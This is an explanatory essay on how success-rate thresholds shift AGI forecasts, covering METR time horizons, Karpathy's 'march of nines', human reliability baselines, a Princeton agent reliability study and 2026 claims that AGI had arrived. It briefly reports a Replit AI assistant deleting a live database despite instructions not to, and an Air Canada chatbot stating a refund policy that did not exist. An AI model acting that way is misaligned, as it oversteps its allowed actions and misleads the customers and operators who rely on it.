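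METR's logistic curve gives longer delays. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 10.7 times its 80% horizon. At the slope this ratio implies, the 99% horizon is 11.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is 17 behind. At four months per doubling, the delays are about 45 and 68 months.

These calculations are illustrative. They assume that the slope of the curve stays the same as models improve and that the doubling time stays at four months. They also apply the curves far outside the range of success rates that METR can measure.

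Still, the example shows how much the success rate in a definition of AGI can change its date. Suppose a forecaster defines AGI as a system that completes week-long software tasks, and the best model reached a one-week 50% horizon in November 2026. If the definition requires a 50% success rate, AGI arrived that month. If it requires 99%, AGI arrives in November 2028 under constant risk or August 2030 under the logistic curve. If it requires 99.9%, the dates are January 2030 and July 2032. Forecasters could agree on every measurement and the future trend and still disagree about the date by more than five years.

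### How much the delay depends on the curve

Constant risk fits Opus 4.5 poorly. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR reported. Ord had already noticed that people don't fit the pattern. In METR's data they had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, so constant risk would give them about 0.4% at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the predicted figure as 6.25%, which does not follow from his formula.)

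Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds a shape parameter k to Ord's model:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

The risk of failure is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. When k is below 1, an agent that has got through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up his earlier hypothesis. He put the typical k for AI agents at about 0.6.

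Falling risk improves the odds of success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon but worsens them on shorter tasks, because more of the failures come early. The table applies the three curves to a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The delays again assume that the horizon doubles every four months.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Delay to 99% | Delay to 99.9% |
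|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 93 min | 4 min | 25 s | 24 months | 38 months |
| Falling risk, k = 0.6 | 44 min | 15 s | 0.3 s | 41 months | 63 months |
| Logistic, through both measured values | 27 min | 7 s | 0.1 s | 45 months | 68 months |

The horizons in the lower right are hard to take seriously. The shortest tasks in METR's suite take a person about one second, so a horizon of a tenth of a second refers to work that it has never tested and that hardly counts as a task.

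The slope is uncertain too, even if the logistic form is right. METR discovered in early 2026 that a fitting error had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised strong models' 50% horizons and lowered their 80% horizons. Opus 4.5's two values predate the correction. But Opus 4.6's corrected values give almost the same delays, 45 and 67 months, so the error is probably not the main reason for the shallow slope.

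Errors in the human task times may matter more. METR estimates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's guess within a factor of four. If METR lists some five-hour tasks as one-hour tasks, a model will seem to fail at short tasks more often than it does, which flattens the curve. METR's rough adjustment for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes. Those values shorten the delays to about 34 and 52 months. Mythos Preview's horizons give delays of 31 and 47 months, or more if its true 50% horizon is well above 16 hours.

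Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims the opposite, that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten because it ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task. Its chance can be at most 20 points higher on easier one-hour tasks, but up to 80 points lower on harder ones. Its average over all one-hour tasks is therefore likely to be below 80%, and it averages 80% only on shorter tasks. At 50%, the chance can rise or fall by the same amount, so the effect largely cancels out. METR's own alternative curves, by contrast, raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to a factor of two. Because these estimates differ so much, even the 80% horizon is an unreliable basis for predicting the 99% horizon.

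### How much the delay depends on the trend

The doubling time matters almost as much. The 6.1 doublings in the constant-risk model take 18 months at METR's shortest doubling time of 89 days, and 39 months at the long-run one of 196 days.

The rate may not stay constant either. In November 2026 METR reported on a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called its estimate very uncertain. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. If horizons doubled twice as fast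 from now on, every delay in the table would halve.

Ramez Naam thinks that the trend on METR's chart already overstates progress in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares extrapolations from the chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He reports that at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Both findings could be true if Anthropic's models are improving faster on problems that software can grade than on messier work. The date of AGI, if defined as dependable performance across most cognitive tasks, would then depend on the slower trend.

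### What a 50% success rate can tell a user

Critics of the 50% bar point out that nobody would keep a pharmacist who got half the doses wrong. Under the rule behind the two-bar definition, a system with a 50% success rate is worth using without review only if an error does no more harm than a success does good. METR agrees that a 50% horizon of several hours does not mean people can hand over every shorter task, and says some work is worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%.

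A 50% success rate can still be useful when mistakes are easy to find. Suppose a programmer needs four hours to do a job herself, or half an hour to explain it to a model and check the result. If the model succeeds half the time, and she does the job herself whenever it fails, she spends 2.5 hours on average instead of four. She saves time as long as the model succeeds more than one time in eight. This assumes that her check, such as a thorough set of automatic tests, catches every mistake. If she misses one and it reaches her customers, she could easily lose the time she saved.

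METR chose a 50% success rate mainly because testers can estimate the horizon most reliably at that level, where a model has plenty of both successes and failures and the curve is steepest. On Opus 4.5's curve, raising the required success rate from 50% to 51% shortens the horizon by about 7%, while raising it from 98% to 99% shortens it by 70%. A one-point error in the measured success rate therefore distorts the horizon far more near the top of the curve than in the middle.

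METR also argues that the choice of success rate has little effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days for the 50% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, the 50% horizon is a good guide to how fast dependable performance is improving, but not to when a model will be dependable enough. When two horizons double at the same rate, the one for the higher success rate always reaches a given task length later, and the delay stays constant.

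The agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than it looks because METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve. Results on hard tasks therefore influence the 80% horizon, and results on easy tasks influence the 50% one. METR tested this by editing Opus 4.6's record so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, as expected, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from twelve hours to nine. Strictly better results lowered the 50% horizon because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on easy tasks.

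### Why the tasks cannot support a claim of 99.9%

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues said they could not confidently measure one even at 95%. Demonstrating a 99.9% success rate requires about 3,000 independent trials without an error. METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks, spread across lengths from one second to more than twenty hours, and running the same task eight times does not produce eight independent trials.

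METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. By the same reasoning, measuring a 99.9% horizon would take about 3,000 per band.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, since every model's 99% horizon would be zero if 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair. METR therefore says that the share of faulty tasks must be far below 1% to measure a 99% horizon. For a 99.9% horizon, it would have to be far below 0.1%, so a set of 3,000 tasks could contain hardly any faulty ones. In the January update alone, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring was wrong.

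The existing data include too few tasks to determine which curve to use for estimating horizons at very high success rates. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fit seven language models better, and the logistic curve fit seven others better. The two curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information lies. At 99%, according to Ord, the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic one. That difference is more than four doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the current pace. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

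METR adds that tasks for measuring a 99% horizon would have to be very short, since models come close to that success rate only on short tasks. Short tasks are cheaper to run in large numbers, but METR finds it harder to design them and to measure how long people take on them. Even a well-designed set might show only that a model is 99.9% reliable on tasks lasting a few seconds. Hamilton doubts that such results would carry over to long tasks, where a model has to notice and fix its own mistakes.

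## Counting nines and matching human reliability

METR has too few tasks to measure how soon a model will reach 99.9%. Some forecasters instead reason from how long it took engineers to make other machines dependable. They count progress in nines, where each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. A system that is right 90% of the time has one nine, one that is right 99% of the time has two, and one that meets the 99.9% bar for critical tasks has three.

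### Karpathy's march of nines

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, why self-driving cars had taken so long. Karpathy answered that in some fields a demonstration is easy but a product is very hard. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, gave Karpathy a faultless ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the problem was almost solved. More than ten years later, he still did not consider it finished.

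He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thought his team had got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, and said more remained.

Each additional nine takes the same amount of work but prevents fewer failures. Over 1,000 drives, raising reliability from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine. Karpathy applied the argument to work in which failures have serious consequences. He exempted most "vibe coding", in which people let AI write software without reading it closely.

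He gave no measurements to show that each nine takes equal work, and there is reason to expect the work to grow, because engineers have to find failures before they can fix them. At 90% reliability they see ten failures in about 100 trials, but at 99.9% they need about 10,000 trials. The work per nine stays the same only if each trial takes much less work. A carmaker with a growing fleet might manage that, and so might a developer whose agents do millions of tasks a day, as long as someone notices when a task fails.

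### The dates that follow from it

At two or three nines in five years, each nine takes 20 to 30 months. Going from 90% to 99.9% adds two nines and would take roughly three to five years, while reaching 99.999% adds four and would take about seven to ten. A system that was at 90% when Karpathy gave the interview would reach 99.9% between early 2029 and late 2030, and 99.999% between mid-2032 and late 2035.

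Karpathy said that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, did not yet work as substitutes for employees, and he did not claim that any system had reached 90% across most cognitive tasks. He used the definition of AGI he remembered from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. He called the usual omission of physical work from the definition a major concession, and guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work that people could do from home.

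He explained his estimate of about a decade by listing missing abilities, such as learning continually and using a computer, and said that after 15 years of watching predictions in the field, "it just feels like a decade to me". Fortune (2025) reported this as "at least a decade", which is slightly stronger than what he said. His years at Tesla did make him more cautious about dates, but he did not reach this estimate by counting nines either, so its match with the slow route to 99.999% is probably a coincidence.

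METR's data on software allow a rough comparison. If time horizons double every four months, going from 90% to 99.9% reliability on tasks of a fixed length takes about 27 months assuming a constant risk of failure throughout a task, and just under four years using the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.5. The logistic figure falls within the Tesla range, but this is weak support for Karpathy's pace because the choice of curve alone changes the answer by more than a year and a half.

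### Whether driving is a good model for software

One of Patel's objections to Karpathy was that self-driving cars took so long to develop because a crash can kill people, whereas most software mistakes do little harm. Karpathy replied that a mistake in software that many people depend on can expose the personal data of millions, so the potential harm is almost unbounded. Patel added, in Karpathy's favour, that a coding agent could produce seven years of human output in far less time, so even a very low error rate would produce frequent errors.

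Another objection was that self-driving teams spent much of their time teaching cars to recognize objects and cope with unfamiliar scenes, whereas today's language models already have a good deal of common sense when a company starts to adapt them. Moving a model into a new line of work might therefore be like moving a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy accepted that language models have more general intelligence than a driving system, but he doubted how much of the problem this solves, because the models are still fallible and have many gaps.

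He conceded more on cost, agreeing that software should spread much faster than self-driving cars because each additional car has to be built and fitted with sensors, while another copy of a model needs only computing power. He still expected delays from law, insurance and public resistance.

Software has another advantage over driving that neither of them stressed, because a programmer can test an agent's code in a safe copy of the system and discard it if it fails, while nobody can undo a collision. Where such testing is possible, the agent doesn't need to reach a high number of nines alone, so driving is a poor guide to how soon it becomes useful. Driving is a better guide for tasks in which agents act directly on the world, such as sending money or setting a drug dose.

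### What Karpathy has said since

Within weeks of the interview, Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents, and in December the proportions were reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. By February he was describing agents as reliable, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. In March, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported that Karpathy had stopped writing code himself. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) calls this a complete reversal.

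The reversal was about how useful agents are, rather than how often they are right. In January Karpathy still complained that models make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, and write 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code matters to watch them "like a hawk", The Decoder reports. An agent that goes from failing at most tasks to succeeding at 90% of them, which is only the first nine by Karpathy's count, can transform a programmer's day if the programmer catches the remaining errors.

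Karpathy doesn't appear to have published a new date for AGI. In October 2026, Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reported his view that advanced agents can finish highly technical work in weeks that might have taken experienced professionals years. He also warned that people struggle to review the combined output of thousands of agents. If he is right, human checking will make up for less of the agents' unreliability over time, and the later nines will matter more. Karpathy now has a stake in the subject. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that he joined the company on May 19, 2026, to work on using its Claude models to speed up research on training.

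### A bar set at human reliability

Some sceptics of near-term AGI use a stricter definition, under which a system must be at least as reliable as people. If people do a task correctly 99.999% of the time, the system must do so at least as often. It must also learn from as few examples as people need, adapt to new problems as well as they do and produce ideas as original as theirs. Karpathy's definition also requires human performance, but it has no separate requirement for reliability.

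The 99.999% figure is only an example. It allows one error in 100,000 attempts. Whether people are that reliable at critical tasks depends on the field and on what counts as an attempt.

Patel estimated that human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, but he named no source. The two figures don't match for a typical American, who drives about 13,500 miles a year and would take 30 years to cover 400,000. Patel presumably meant crashes, because drivers make small mistakes all the time. As a crash rate, his mileage figure is about right. US police record roughly six million crashes a year over about 3.2 trillion vehicle miles, or one every half-million miles. Many of those crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average driver is in a crash more often than that.

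The table converts one crash per 400,000 miles into a success rate in three ways.

| What counts as one attempt | Share of attempts without a crash |
|---|---|
| A mile | 99.99975% |
| A ten-mile trip | 99.9975% |
| A year of driving (13,500 miles) | About 97% |

The same driver can meet a 99.999% threshold if testers count miles and miss it if they count trips, so a definition stated in nines has to specify the unit. The kind of error matters as much. The US has about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or roughly one for every eight million ten-mile trips, so human drivers are far more than 99.999% reliable if only fatal errors count.

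Doctors are much further from five nines, or 99.999% accuracy. Hardeep Singh and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 5% of US adults in outpatient care, or 12 million people a year, experience a diagnostic error. That is a success rate of about 95%, with 5,000 times as many errors as five nines would allow. The comparison is loose, because the estimate counts patients rather than individual diagnoses, and because reviewers who know how an illness turned out may judge the original doctor harshly. But even an error rate ten times lower would be 500 times too high for five nines.

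A bar set at human reliability can therefore be much lower than one based on harm. A diagnostic system that is right 96% of the time might match doctors but would still fail the 99.9% condition of the two-bar definition. The human bar can also be the higher of the two. People almost never fail to recognize their own names, so matching them would be an extremely strict requirement, even though a mistake usually does no harm.

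The result also depends on which people AI is compared with. Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, argues for a comparison with the weaker half of office workers, because companies would replace them first. He thinks this standard is low and isn't rising, while AI is improving. He also points out that companies deploy models with software that supplies documents and coordinates the work, which can make up for many of a model's weaknesses. He defines AGI by whether companies actually replace workers, and expects it before 2028. His low opinion of ordinary workers rests on anecdote, and he doesn't say how often they make mistakes. But his choice of comparison helps explain how he and Karpathy could largely agree about the limits of models and still differ by years on the date.

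### Why an organisation can be more reliable than its staff

Organisations can make few serious mistakes even when their employees make errors at ordinary rates, because other people and rules catch errors before they do damage. Suppose a clerk enters one payment in 200 incorrectly. A colleague who reviews the payments catches nine in ten of the mistakes, and the bank's software blocks half of the rest. Only one payment in 4,000 then goes out wrong, so the office is 99.975% accurate even though the clerk is 99.5% accurate.

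This works only if the checks fail on different payments, as is also true when one AI model checks another. Organisations also reduce harm in ways that don't involve accuracy. Staff ask when they are unsure, a bank can recall a payment, and a hospital can monitor a patient for signs that the first diagnosis was wrong.

Whether an AI system matches human reliability thus depends on what it replaces. If it takes over the clerk's job and the checks remain, it needs to be about as good as the clerk, provided the reviewer can spot its mistakes as easily as a person's. If it takes over the whole office, it has to match the office, which in this example makes one-twentieth as many errors as the clerk.

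People can also be part of a system that looks automatic. Karpathy told Patel that remote staff help self-driving cars more than passengers might expect, though he said he did not know the details of Waymo's operation. He expected AI in call centres to handle perhaps 80% of the volume and pass the rest to people. Such a company could be highly reliable overall even though its AI alone would fall well short of any human standard.

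A company loses these protections when it lets an AI system deal with customers directly. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling to a family funeral. Its policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

### A hundred steps at 99%

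Long tasks raise the reliability that a system needs at each step. Suppose a task has n steps, the system gets each one right with probability q, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is

$$P = q^{\,n}$$

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a system with 99% reliability per step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising per-step reliability to 99.9% raises the completion rate to about 90%. Completing 99.9% of critical 100-step tasks requires 99.999% reliability, or five nines, at each step.

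People rarely manage five nines at anything complicated, yet they finish projects with thousands of steps, because they notice many of their mistakes and go back. If a system makes an error at a fraction e of its steps and repairs a share d of those errors before they do damage, the chance of completing the task becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-d)\bigr)^{n}$$

When e is 1% and d is 90%, the success rate over 100 steps is again about 90%. Catching nine errors in ten raises reliability as much as adding a nine to the accuracy of each step, even if the system's first attempts don't improve.

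Tests along the way help even more. Suppose the system runs a test after every ten of the 100 steps and repeats those ten if the test fails. Each block of ten succeeds about 90% of the time, so the system always completes the task eventually, and the repeats add only about 11% to the work.

That calculation assumes a test that catches every error. Some software projects come close to having one, but most other work does not. The calculation also assumes that the system can undo its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from Replit, a coding company, that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Repeating the step would not have brought the data back. The system also has to recognize that something is wrong before it can correct it, and models fail to do this when, as Karpathy complains, they build on unchecked assumptions.

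The assumption that errors are independent matters too. Suppose a system gets 99% of all steps right over a hundred tasks of 100 steps each, and never repairs an error. It completes no tasks if it makes exactly one error in each, but 99 if all its errors fall in a single task. Average accuracy per step is the same in both cases, so it is a poor predictor of how many long tasks the system will finish.

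### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

In their agent reliability study, first released in February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University test several of the properties assumed in these calculations. The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The models attempted the 165 public validation tasks in GAIA, which involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Removing those 24 raised accuracy considerably and made the models' confidence look more justified, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent seem overconfident.

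Rabanser and colleagues measure their four dimensions of reliability with twelve scores. The table summarizes their main tests and how the newer models did.

| Dimension | Main tests | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run every task five times and compare results, actions and costs | Little improvement, with success still varying between runs |
| Robustness | Reword the request, make tools fail, change data formats | Good when tools fail or formats change, modest gains on rewording |
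| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | More realistic confidence, but mixed results in separating right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Fewer violations, with rare severe ones remaining |

Consistency includes how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds each time. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The amount of computation they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

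The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the requests without changing their meaning scores 0.9. Most models still performed well when the researchers made one in five tool calls fail, but the models had more trouble with reworded requests. A person would probably find rewording easier to handle than a broken tool, so human experience is a poor guide to which changes will reduce an agent's accuracy.

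Predictability depends on two abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right and reports 70% confidence on every one. Its confidence is accurate on average, but a user can't tell which 30 answers to check. If it reports 95% on the tasks it got right and 30% on the others, the user can find the errors quickly. The study's main score for predictability, based on the Brier score that forecasters use, rewards both abilities. With $c_i$ for the agent's confidence on task i, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, the score over T tasks is

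$$1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79, and the one that separates its successes from its failures scores 0.97. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, have become better at reporting realistic confidence. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has barely improved and has declined in some of the newest models. Karpathy's call centre would need this ability in order to pass the right calls to people.

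The safety score is 1 minus the expected harm per task, where a severe violation counts as 1 and a mild one as 0.25. An agent that commits one severe violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits four mild ones. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the other dimensions, but the score can still hide a rare disaster among minor violations. On τ-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

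### How reliability moved as accuracy rose

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks have a more regular structure, which makes consistent behaviour easier, but they do not rule out other causes. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than models that don't, although here too reliability improved less than accuracy.

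The scores may understate the true gap. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores about 0.95 for predictability, even though it can't identify any of its errors. Part of a rise in that score can therefore come from higher accuracy alone. Using only five runs also inflates the consistency scores of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds on half its runs should score 0, but over five runs it will score about 0.2 on average. The researchers also switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, so agents in everyday use may vary more.

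The results neither contradict nor confirm Karpathy's march of nines, because five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 attempts, far too few to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. They do show that the other properties don't reliably improve as accuracy increases, at least at the accuracy these models had reached.

One objection is that the distinction will disappear as models improve, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder tests. The objection has some force for a 99.9% bar, because the results of an agent that meets it can vary little between runs of the tested tasks. The agent could still fail when a user words a request differently, or make its rare errors where they do the most harm.

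How testers count repeated runs matters much more at the lower bar of 80%. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success on every run of every task. If one success in five runs is enough for a task to count as solved, the agent needs a success rate of about 28% per run to solve 80% of the tasks, compared with about 96% if it has to succeed all five times.

For critical tasks, a definition could require the system to maintain its score when testers reword requests and make tools fail, and could set a separate limit on severe errors. Not all of these requirements would suit hypothetical tasks. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. A historian who asks five times how Europe would have developed without the printing press may want five different plausible answers.

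## Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

Several prominent people said in 2026 that AGI already existed, but few of them named a test that a system had to pass. The disputes began with models that could write software for hours at a time and peaked in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5

Around the start of 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts risks from AI, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She pointed out that Opus 4.5 couldn't yet do some useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. She didn't think better software around the model would be enough, because AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

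The vending machine example doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers only to "most" work. Without a list of jobs, neither Ball nor Cotra could show whether the model had reached that share.

Cotra preferred a different milestone, an AI population that could keep running and copying itself if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain power plants, mine quartz and make chips. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find that forecast crazy. If so, behind the argument over the word "AGI" there is a larger disagreement about what AI will do next. But nobody can run her test, and she expects a period when people still do a few of the necessary jobs and it isn't clear whether AI could replace them.

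More claims followed in February. *AGI is here*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, judged the models by what its author would have expected of AGI in 2018, including novel reasoning, planning and achieving goals. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd checked similar claims against four prominent definitions and concluded that the models met none of them. He takes OpenAI's definition to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job.

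Todd listed tasks that AI still did worse than almost any person, such as organizing a contractor over several days and navigating simple websites. Some of these examples may have quickly become outdated, since OpenAI made computer use one of Astra's main selling points a few months later. But a model that catches up with people on one of these tasks may still lag on the others.

### Jensen Huang's billion-dollar company

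In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He pointed out that Fridman had not said the company had to last. An AI, he said, might create a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and the company might then go out of business. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

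*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition, because most definitions refer to a vast range of human abilities and a business may not need all of them. Fridman's definition also requires only one success. If 100,000 agents each launched an app and one app was briefly worth $1 billion, AI would have met the definition as Huang reads it, with a success rate of 0.001%. Huang called such a company possible but didn't name one that an AI had built.

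That spring, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, R&D World reported. The figure was his own impression of how close AGI was, and he didn't connect it to a test.

### The September claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold" but didn't say what that threshold was.

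A reporter at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The contract was with Microsoft, and Kahn explains that the 2019 agreement made Microsoft OpenAI's preferred commercial partner for every model short of AGI, so a formal declaration could have changed who sold OpenAI's best models. OpenAI was also far from the $100 billion profit threshold that the companies later adopted, since in March it didn't expect to break even until 2030. Now that the contract's AGI clause is gone, Brockman can announce AGI without legal consequences, which makes his announcement weaker evidence that AGI has arrived.

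On September 6, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that he mentioned OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026) says he sounded as if he was just trying to sell more chips. His financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but he gave readers no definition to check it against.

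The research firm Forrester also concluded that AGI had arrived, using criteria it had published in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judged that Astra just meets the lowest of four stages, which is a system that builds tools, learns during a task and clarifies its goals with people. Forrester wrote the criteria a year earlier, so it couldn't have tailored them to Astra. But its description of the stage includes no success rates, and requires the system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is an odd standard for general intelligence.

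| Who made the claim | When in 2026 | System | Test or number offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Around January | Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI's charter definition |
| *AGI is here* | February | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 | A list of abilities |
| Jensen Huang | March | Existing AI agents | A company worth over $1 billion, even briefly |
| Greg Brockman | September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Benchmark scores, but no definition or threshold |
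| Jensen Huang | September 6 | GPT-6 Astra | None |
| Forrester | September | GPT-6 Astra | Three written criteria without success rates |

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The most widely quoted evidence for Astra is its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve every game.

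The score depends on both whether a system finishes and how efficiently it plays. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system that scored 62.7% could have lost points by failing levels or by using too many actions, so the score isn't the percentage of games it solved.

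Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the more favourable of two harnesses and at its highest effort setting. The result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need to explore much more than people even when it solved a game.

However, the baseline counts only what happens during a game, not what the system learned beforehand. Joscha Bach, a researcher quoted in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, argues that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet first. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can "as efficiently as a human can". Astra matches people by that standard if the count starts with the first move of a game, but probably falls far short if its training is included.

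### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize published two sets of scores for Astra on the same hidden games. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own model. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

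| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a definition of AGI required 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would fail at all six effort settings with the Standard harness and pass at all six with the Provider Adapter. If it required 99%, Astra would pass in only one of the twelve combinations of harness and effort setting. The two headline figures are the best results from different effort settings, so a definition that uses such a threshold has to specify the harness, the effort setting and whether a developer may choose the best of several runs.

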